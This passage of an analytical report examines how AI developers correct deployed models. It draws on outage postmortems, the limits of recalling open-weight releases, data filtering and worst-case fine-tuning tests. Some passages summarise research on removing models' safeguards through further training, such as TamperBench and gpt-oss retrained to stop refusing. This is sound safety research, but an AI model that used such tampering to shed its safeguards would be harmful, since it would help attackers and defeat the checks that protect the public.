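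Sagan also argued that people take less care when they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes, and take bigger risks when they trust a backup. Before the *Challenger* launch, managers who had wanted to postpone it changed their minds after an official reminded them that the joint had a second seal, but the cold had stiffened both seals. Other scholars blame schedule pressure or a gradual acceptance of risk for the launch. A team that trusts its rollback might likewise release a model after fewer tests, but none of the AI companies' postmortems reports this, so it is still conjecture.

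In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) thought that an earlier article in the same journal, probably Sagan's, had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the shared cause, but this support is modest because the simulation was built on Sagan's own hypotheses.

Downer adds that a backup depends on a mechanism to detect that a part has failed and switch over. More duplication can't solve this, because a duplicate of that mechanism would need another mechanism to manage it. Backups can also fail unnoticed while idle. US regulators once criticised the Boeing 737 because the reserve part of its rudder control could break without anyone knowing.

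### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

In December 2024, a monitoring program that OpenAI had installed to make its services more reliable disrupted all of them for over four hours, according to the company's postmortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters. In each cluster, software called Kubernetes uses controllers to manage a group of machines. The machines that answer users can mostly work without the controllers but rely on them for DNS, the directory that services use to find each other's addresses.

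The new program made every machine send requests that took the controllers a lot of work, and the work per request grew with the size of the cluster. If that work grows in proportion to size, the total load grows with the square of size, so a cluster with 100 times as many machines puts 10,000 times the load on its controllers. OpenAI tried the program on a test cluster the day before and saw no problem. Its engineers had checked how much memory and processor time the program used, but not how much work it gave the controllers.

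Each machine keeps a temporary copy, or cache, of the addresses it has looked up in the directory, so services could still find each other after the controllers began to fail. These copies expired over about 20 minutes, and during that time the services looked healthy and the rollout continued.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 p.m. | Engineers approve the change and start the release process |
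| 2:51 p.m. | The program begins to reach the clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts go off |
| 3:16 p.m. | The first customers notice problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 p.m. | The program has reached every cluster |
| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers begin moving traffic away from affected clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | The disruption peaks |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last clusters recover |

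OpenAI found the cause within three minutes of the first alert, but needed more than four hours to recover fully. Engineers had to remove the program through the controllers, which were too overloaded for them to access. They shrank the clusters, blocked new requests to the controllers and added controller capacity, all at the same time, until they regained enough control to remove the program. With the GPT-4o update, by contrast, most of the delay had come before anyone recognised the fault.

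*Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up*, a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, compares this with Facebook's 2021 outage, when a network failure also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate it. The post also points out that even a canary with real traffic cannot reveal a fault that appears only at full load. That is true if the canary is a small share of the load on each cluster, but OpenAI's clusters are separate, so installing the program on one of the largest and waiting an hour would probably have exposed the fault.

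The cache loosened the coupling by letting services run for about 20 minutes without the controllers. But it also increased interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, because operators could no longer judge the state of the controllers from the state of the services.

### When the old version is no longer safe

A rollback only works if the earlier version is still safe to run. At Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, the earlier version was unsafe, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

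Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders and send the parts to stock exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

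From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. Knight could not see during these stages how the servers would handle the new orders, because the exchange's programme had not started. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

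When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for whether it had bought or sold enough no longer worked. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which then started Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

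The SEC does not say how much of the loss followed the reversal. Staff restored the old code without restoring the conditions in which it had been harmless. An AI company could make the same mistake by restoring an earlier model while keeping the new prompt or tools, a combination it may never have tested.

Disconnecting the router from the market would have been safer, because it didn't require knowing which version was sound. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

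### When removing the cause does not help

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes failures that a feedback loop sustains after their trigger has gone. Suppose a service looks up 1,000 addresses a second. A cache answers 900 of them, and a directory server that can handle 300 a second answers the other 100. If a faulty update empties the cache, all 1,000 lookups go to the server, which falls so far behind that its answers arrive after the service has stopped waiting for them. The cache therefore never refills, and rolling back the update does not help. Engineers have to reduce the traffic to fewer than 300 lookups a second and then increase it gradually as the cache fills.

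OpenAI's outage was only partly like this, because the monitoring program that triggered the failure was still running for much of the outage. The expired caches multiplied the load on the directory servers, which put more pressure on the controllers. After engineers regained control, some clusters remained slow because many services were downloading what they needed at once.

### Faults that reach only some users

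A fault that a team misses during a gradual rollout can be harder to trace later because, as Surfing Complexity notes, the team may struggle to connect it with a change that took effect over many hours or days. Two incidents at Anthropic illustrate this difficulty.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of requests. Another bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

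The third bug sometimes excluded the most likely next word when a model generated text. Anthropic had worked around a similar fault in December 2024. In late August it removed that workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug.

Users' reports seemed to contradict each other. If someone's first message went to the wrong server, their later messages were likely to go there too, while most people noticed nothing. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read.

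The small share also hid the fault in the overall figures. If a fault doubles a complaint rate of 1 per cent but affects only 0.8 per cent of requests, the overall rate rises to 1.008 per cent. In a planned canary, engineers know which requests to compare with the rest. Anthropic's fault reached 0.8 per cent of requests by accident, so the case is stronger evidence against untracked partial exposure than against canaries. Still, Anthropic's normal practice of releasing changes to small canary groups first did not prevent these bugs.

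The repair was also slow. Anthropic began releasing the routing fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar confusion about its programming assistant in spring 2026. The company traced a month of complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Main group affected |
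|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of two models who kept the default setting |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Prompt that limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Users of those two models and the new Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately and announced it in the product, but later called it the wrong trade-off. From 26 March to 7 April, either, both or neither of the first two changes could affect a given user. Each further change doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten changes that each reach only some users can put up to 1,024 versions of a product into use at once.

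Other experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. Anthropic was testing a new way of queuing messages internally, and a separate change to how the assistant displayed its reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. They found the problem with the prompt by removing lines from it and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop in quality.

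Anthropic's explanation has some outside support. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* reports that Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files found symptoms that closely matched these causes. InfoQ also quotes a user who warned that people notice a drop in quality during a conversation, but in an automated process it may not show until three tasks later.

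Anthropic responded by promising more gradual rollouts and longer waiting periods. With several changes under way at once, these measures will help only if engineers record which users received which change.

### Cloudflare and changes that skip the rollout

Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025. Both involved configuration that reached its whole network without a gradual rollout, much like CrowdStrike's rules file.

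According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions on 18 November doubled the size of a file that its bot detection software used. The company says the file went to every machine and crashed the software because it exceeded a size limit (quoted in Willison, 2025). Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reports that the company at first wrongly suspected an attack.

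On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that, as Converge Digest explains, reaches every machine within seconds. This triggered a bug in some servers' switch-off mechanism that had gone unnoticed for seven years, according to sysdesign-wiki's unofficial digest *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* gives the company's estimate that the resulting outage affected 28 per cent of its web traffic.

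The December outage is a strong example of Perrow's argument, because it began with a security fix, a testing tool and an off switch. But it also supports gradual rollout, since the outage came from the change applied instantly, not the one released gradually. A fast way to release changes is still useful in an emergency. Cloudflare reversed the change and restored service after 25 minutes, according to Cyber Daily, whereas Anthropic took two weeks to finish releasing its routing fix.

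### Do the remedies make the system simpler?

OpenAI announced five remedies after its outage:

- gradual rollout of all infrastructure changes, with checks on the controllers as well as the services
- tests in which engineers deliberately release a bad change or make the machines run without the controllers
- emergency access to the controllers
- separation of the services from the controllers
- faster restarts, with better caches, limits on requests and regular drills

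Separating the services from the controllers comes closest to making the system simpler. Dulac and colleagues criticise Perrow for treating redundancy as the only way to engineer safety, when many other methods, including decoupling, add no complexity and some reduce it. OpenAI's services would still need some way to find each other, so the company may have to add a new directory. But an overloaded controller would no longer both stop the service and lock out the people who could repair it.

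Emergency access adds complexity. Engineers will rarely use it, so it could stop working without anyone noticing, and an intruder might use it too. After a four-hour outage, it is probably still worth having if someone tests it regularly. Better caches could shorten a restart, but they could also hide the next fault unless monitoring checks the controllers directly.

Making one change at a time reduces the number of combinations that engineers have to consider. Anthropic's plan to test the effect of each line in its system prompt is a limited version of this. But it also delays releases. If a team makes 20 changes a week and watches each for two days before starting the next, a week's changes take 40 days to release. As with gradual rollouts, teams would be tempted to exempt urgent fixes.

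Rehearsing a rollback adds no permanent parts and can reveal a backup that has stopped working, but rehearsals carry their own risks. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery, and one trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of what it lost in August 2012.

Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that by default gives configuration changes a gradual rollout, monitoring and automatic rollback. Teams previously had to arrange these themselves and did so inconsistently. One standard method is easier to understand than many local ones, but a fault in Snapstone could now affect every change that depends on it. Downer's warning about the systems that manage backups applies to Snapstone, which has to be at least as reliable as the most critical service it controls.

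Most of these remedies add parts, and they are worthwhile where the new part is simpler than the failure it prevents. We can't tell from these incidents whether safeguards cause more outages than they prevent, because companies rarely publish a postmortem about a fault that a canary caught. Some of the best remedies are very small. The SEC thought, for example, that a written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation could have averted Knight's loss. But Sagan's caution about guards also applies to technicians, since each may assume that the other has looked carefully.

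## What remains possible once a model's weights are public?

Rollback, patching and withdrawal depend on the developer running the model. An open-weight model is a file of trained parameters that anyone can download and run, so after publication the developer controls only its own copy. O'Brien and colleagues limited their 2023 framework of deployment corrections to hosted models for this reason, and called such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open ones. Most of the measures a developer can take with an open model must come before publication.

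### Why publication ends the developer's control

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI could reverse its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

A recall fails if even one person keeps a copy and shares it. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 1 per cent chance of later uploading it elsewhere, independently of the others. After 100 downloads, the chance that nobody will upload it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After 1,000 downloads, it is about one in 23,000.

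The developer can publish a corrected version, but only people who choose to install it will benefit. Patches for open models therefore help with accidents, since users have a good reason to fix a model that gives wrong answers. They do little about misuse, because someone using the model to write malware has no reason to install them. A fault like GPT-4o's flattery falls between these cases, as some users liked the faulty version.

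The developer also can't see how people use a model on their own machines, so it can't detect misuse or cut off the people responsible. It can publish filters alongside the weights, but users don't have to run them. Further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

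### Attempts to take a model back

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama models only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the whole set appeared on the forum 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests that described the copies as copyright infringement, and Vice found that at least one repository had gone offline. But CyberScoop reported that the model was still easy to get through several torrents. Torrent users pass a file directly to one another, so there is no central host to receive a takedown request.

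Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model its researchers announced on 15 April 2024 and deleted within hours because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team blamed its unfamiliarity with a new release process. Company rules required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

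People copied the model within a few hours. 404 Media reported that several had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, was already offering it, and later published toxicity test results for it. WizardLM-2 was a variant of Mixtral-8x22B, which was already public, so the surviving copies probably added little danger, and the case is better evidence of how quickly public weights spread than of the harm they cause.

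The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator in use since 2022, from the model's main host, Hugging Face, on 29 August 2024. Stanford researchers had named it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them wanted distributors to withdraw models trained on a dataset that had contained child abuse images. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Two commentators in IEEE Spectrum thought their own questions had prompted the removal.

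Users had a replacement on the same platform within days. The community copy was last updated on 7 September 2024. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for it in April 2025 and 2.36 million by November 2025. The count evidently covers a recent period, since a running total could not fall. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* shows that at least one other copy was still online in August 2026.

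Hugging Face let these copies stay, so the case does not show what a host could achieve by trying to remove them all. A ban on one site can also move the models to another. In 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors. Users archived them, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Removing a model from its main host still makes it harder to find and breaks software that downloads it automatically, which may put off casual users but not someone determined to get it.

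### Waiting before publication

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but a developer can host the model first and publish the weights later. While hosting it, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, improve the safeguards, and let trial users retrain the model. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer would leave this retraining largely unrestricted, because the purpose is to see how people would misuse the model once it was open. As with a canary, though, serious attackers may wait for the full release.

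Some forms of release fall between fully open and fully closed. A developer can give users most of a model and keep some of its layers on a server. Users then can't run the model without the server, but they may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and constantly exchanging data with the server slows the model down. The developer can also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

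A developer can also release smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, so that the first release, which can't be undone, makes only a less capable model public. But if the small model causes no harm, developers still learn little about abilities that only appear in the larger one.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Developers have mostly tried to make finished models refuse dangerous requests or to remove dangerous knowledge from them, but these defences are weak against further training. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of new defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples, while independent testers usually break them within several hundred training steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, some with added defences, and undid the safeguards of every one while preserving most of the model's abilities.

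A model may be harder to retrain if it never learned the material. Kyle O'Brien (not the Joe O'Brien of the deployment corrections framework), Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. A filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. In one version, the researchers removed every flagged document, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In another, a small AI model rechecked the flagged documents used in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back, which lowered the share removed in that phase to about 5 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

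The researchers then tested the models on fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 per cent. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

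The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what the best earlier defences could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is still not a large amount, because anyone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing time. The research dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and material about real weapons might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of an obstacle getting such material would be.

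Filtering does not stop a model from using a document that someone gives it, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject, stopped them from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied documents. Adding deliberately false biology texts to the training data did not help. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text. All these results come from small models that lag behind the best open models of their size.

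Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model scored no lower on biology than a comparable model trained without this reduction. A model can probably learn most of a subject from half the available texts.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical texts out of the training data and also interspersed ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such texts. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also removes some of the knowledge the developer wants to keep, although this trade-off improved as the models grew. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and a 1-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards.

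*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests hosting two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for trusted users. Adding the missing material back would take relatively few resources for the developer, but still many for an attacker. A company could also publish the filtered version's weights and host the complete one. This would suit biology better than cybersecurity, where attack and defence require so much of the same knowledge that filtering might make the public version less useful to defenders.

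Some developers of biological AI models already filter their training data. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on those genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But it is unclear how much the filtering had achieved, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, because nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

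### Testing for the worst case

Since other people can retrain an open model, tests of the version the developer publishes do not show how dangerous it could become. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make private copies dangerous by training them to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

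They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average.

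Retraining barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. It never completed a whole attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, but someone would probably notice them on a live system. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field.

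These tests are much more informative than checking whether the published model refuses. They can still underestimate the danger, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try putting the filtered biology texts back. The tests also show only what people could do with the model in 2025, and better tools and methods can improve an old model years after its release. The developer of a hosted model could respond with new restrictions, but gpt-oss has to remain safe enough under methods that nobody had invented when OpenAI tested it. OpenAI could have required a wide margin below the danger level, but there is no established way to decide how wide.

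Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025, limited to one per organisation. The documentation for six families described some filtering or selection of data for safety. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of malicious retraining, and none mentioned staged release or training to resist tampering. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

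### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with other open models. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored as well or nearly as well. According to the marginal-risk argument, this is the comparison that matters, because withholding a model prevents no harm if an attacker can do the same thing with one already public. The same reasoning applies to search engines and textbooks. O'Brien and colleagues note that when a model needs a web search to find dangerous information, a person could often run the search without the model.

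If anything, the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival models for maximum danger. But the scores often differed by only a few points, which is similar to the statistical noise. The tests also don't measure how easy a model is to run or how often it invents facts, both of which affect its usefulness to an attacker.

Wallace and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, that a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if no single release adds much. Suppose experts score 60 on a test and the best open model scores 30. If ten companies publish models one after another, each scoring 3 points higher than the last, open models will match the experts, yet every company can truthfully say that its release made little difference. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

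Defenders of the marginal-risk argument can reply that the tenth company would not have lowered the total risk by holding back. That is a good reason not to single out a company whose model only matches what is already public. It doesn't excuse a company whose release would be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, however small its step. It also doesn't justify treating a hosted model as equivalent to an open one with the same score, because the hosted model can still be withdrawn.

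### How long staged access can last

Open models also limit how long a company can usefully restrict a hosted one. Casper and colleagues, relying on research from 2024 and 2025, estimate that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. That estimate is old for such a fast-moving field, and it describes general ability. An attacker needs only one open model that is good at a particular task, so the lag in cybersecurity may be shorter or longer.

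Suppose open models lag closed ones by nine months. If a company restricts its new model for nine months, defenders have that long to prepare. If it restricts the model for two years, attackers can still get the same capability from an open model after nine months, so the other 15 months only keep the model from potential customers. Vetting users more carefully does not extend the defenders' head start, though a leak like Llama's could end it sooner.

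Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of 6 to 12 months would end the head start between October 2026 and April 2027. In early November, open-source maintainers still seemed to have most of the reported flaws left to fix, so attackers could get a similar model while many flaws are still unfixed.

How long open models lag depends partly on their developers' choices. If every developer of open models kept a dangerous subject out of the training data, open models would take longer to catch up in that subject, but one capable developer that didn't filter its data would be enough to undo this.

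### Open weights as a form of decoupling

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it, which rules out recalling a dangerous model but also protects users from losing a useful one. A hospital running an open model on its own servers could have kept using it through both the suspension of Fable 5 and OpenAI's outage of December 2024.

Users of an open model can also stay with a version they have tested. OpenAI's April 2025 update reached ChatGPT users whether they wanted it or not, but nobody can change a file on someone else's computer in this way. If the old version has a fault, users with enough skill can repair it without waiting for the supplier. Casper and colleagues add that open models allow independent safety research and spread power more widely. Open models also give defenders access without a place on an approved list, which matters because most of the organisations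 that need better security would never have been among Glasswing's first 200.

In Perrow's terms, these copies loosen the coupling between a service and its supplier, because they are substitutes that nobody had to plan for. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he came to favour dispersed systems over concentrated ones. On this view, making every customer depend on one company's servers, so that the company can switch the model off, creates a single point of failure for all of them.

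This argument is strong when applied to outages, bad updates and suppliers who disappear. It is much weaker for misuse, because every copy of a model can do everything the original could, whereas splitting a 90-tonne store of chlorine into nine stores of 10 tonnes makes the worst possible leak smaller. Copies also share the original's errors, and many users can't run a large model themselves, so they rely on hosting companies that can also fail or withdraw it.

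The dangers of open weights depend more on having the newest model than some of the benefits do. The dangers of misuse come mainly from the most capable models, while a hospital that needs a fallback for summarising records can probably manage with an open model that is a year old. The hospital would therefore lose little if developers hosted new models for a period before publishing the weights. A security team without approved access to the hosted model would lose more, because it needs to find flaws before attackers do and last year's model would miss some of them.

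## What happens when many services depend on the same model?

A developer can switch off a hosted model as quickly when 10,000 services depend on it as when 100 do, but doing so causes more damage. In their framework for deployment corrections, O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to worsen as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will then press the developer to keep the model running.

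In Perrow's terms, integration tightens coupling by removing slack and substitutes. A clinic that has just begun to summarise its letters with a model can go back to its typists the next morning. Two years later, the typists may have left and the booking system may read the summaries automatically. If the developer then withdraws the model, bookings stop within minutes and nobody is available to do the work by hand.

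### Comparing the harms

Suppose a model develops a fault that takes ten days to repair. While the model runs, the fault costs each service that uses it £1,000 a day in bad decisions. Early on, 100 services use the model, and each would lose £200 a day without it, because staff still know the old method. Later, 10,000 services use it, and each would lose £5,000 a day without it. With a working fallback, each service's daily loss from going without the model would fall to £100 early on and £500 later.

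| Stage | Keep the model running | Shut it down without fallbacks | Shut it down with fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 100 services | £1 million | £0.2 million | £0.1 million |
| Late, 10,000 services | £100 million | £500 million | £50 million |

Early on, shutting down does less harm with or without fallbacks. Later, it does less harm only if the services have fallbacks, because each service's loss has risen from £200 to £5,000 a day. Of the two trends that O'Brien and colleagues describe, only deeper reliance changes which choice is better. Wider adoption increases the harm from both choices, but the number of services multiplies every figure in a row equally.

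A complete shutdown makes sense only if nearly all the services have a fallback. If a fraction f of the late adopters have one, the average daily loss in pounds is 500f + 5,000(1 − f), which is below £1,000 only when f exceeds about 89 per cent. A developer that knows which customers have fallbacks can do better by withdrawing the model only from them. If half of the late adopters have fallbacks, selective withdrawal costs £75 million, compared with £100 million for carrying on and £275 million for a complete shutdown.

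That works only when the harm falls on the service that uses the model. A customer who misuses the model can endanger everyone. Suppose the fault might instead help an attacker do £10 billion of damage during the ten days. Early on, a shutdown without fallbacks is worthwhile if the chance of this is above 1 in 50,000. Later, the chance has to be above 1 in 20 without fallbacks, or 1 in 200 with them. A developer whose customers have come to rely on its model therefore needs much stronger evidence of danger to justify a shutdown, and gathering it takes time.

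### How dependent users already are

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026. *The Cost of Reversal*, a tianpan.co blog post on managing AI products, reports that the retirement led to petitions with thousands of signatures and a campaign called #Keep4o. It also mentions academic work that distinguishes "instrumental dependency", where people have built a model into their work, from "relational attachment" to the way it talks.

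People who were attached to the older model's manner did not see the newer one as a substitute. This matters for safety because a model's manner may be what a developer needs to correct, as with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. But the petitions do not show how many users would have suffered without the older model, and OpenAI eventually retired it.

Companies that build on these models get more time. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 would stop working in its programming interface on 11 December, about 16 months after its release. Requests to a retired model return an error, and versions that customers trained from it stop working on the same day. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much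 for input.

TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google instead planned to redirect requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones from 1 December. The customer's software keeps working, but its answers, speed and cost change. Customers can easily see an error, disruptive as it is, but may not notice a redirect until the different answers cause trouble.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, shows how a withdrawal can affect people who have no contract with the developer. In August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying the tool on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other Elon Musk companies had broken them. It gave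 76 days' notice, the longest its contract allowed.

The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline came and agreed on 2 December to keep supplying the tool, by then renamed Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). If it had, programmers could have connected Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts, but *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that several of the tool's most convenient features would not have worked that way.

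The reversal is only weak evidence that dependence makes withdrawal harder. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new agreement has stronger rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, which may have met OpenAI's objection. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind and that commercial motives are only conjecture.

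The losses that outages cause dependent services are harder to establish. The published figures for the OpenAI and Cloudflare outages cover the suppliers' interruptions, not their customers' losses. tianpan.co suggests that a company measure its own dependence by briefly switching a feature off for a small group of users and counting the complaints and cancellations.

### Errors that services share

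Services that use the same model also share its mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields of a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool, each choosing between a shared algorithm and its own, less accurate human recruiter. It shows that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even without a sudden failure.

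An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one person from the same three candidates, one excellent and two equally ordinary. The algorithm identifies the excellent candidate 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ranks all three at random. Each firm's recruiter ranks candidates in the same way but identifies the excellent one only 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other recruiter. If both firms use the algorithm, the excellent candidate goes unhired 6.7 per cent of the time, because the firm that chooses second uses the same ranking as the first. If each firm uses its own recruiter, this happens only 3 per cent of the time.

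Yet each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method the other uses. When the firms are equally likely to choose first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm has a 46.7 per cent chance of getting the excellent candidate with the algorithm and a 45.7 per cent chance with its recruiter. If the rival uses a recruiter, those chances are 52.3 and 48.5 per cent. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm, although together they would hire better if both used recruiters.

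Later work suggests that this loss is usually small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on it and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that one shared system could combine the information in many separate algorithms and make better decisions than they do. Both papers respond well to the worry about average quality, but they don't address withdrawal. Services that all use one combined system still depend on a single system that can fail.

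A shared error may harm the people it affects more than the average error rate suggests. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) studied outcome homogenisation, in which supposedly separate systems all fail the same individual, and compared how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems failed independently. The study found that systems built from shared components can produce this effect, although it did not examine large language models specifically.

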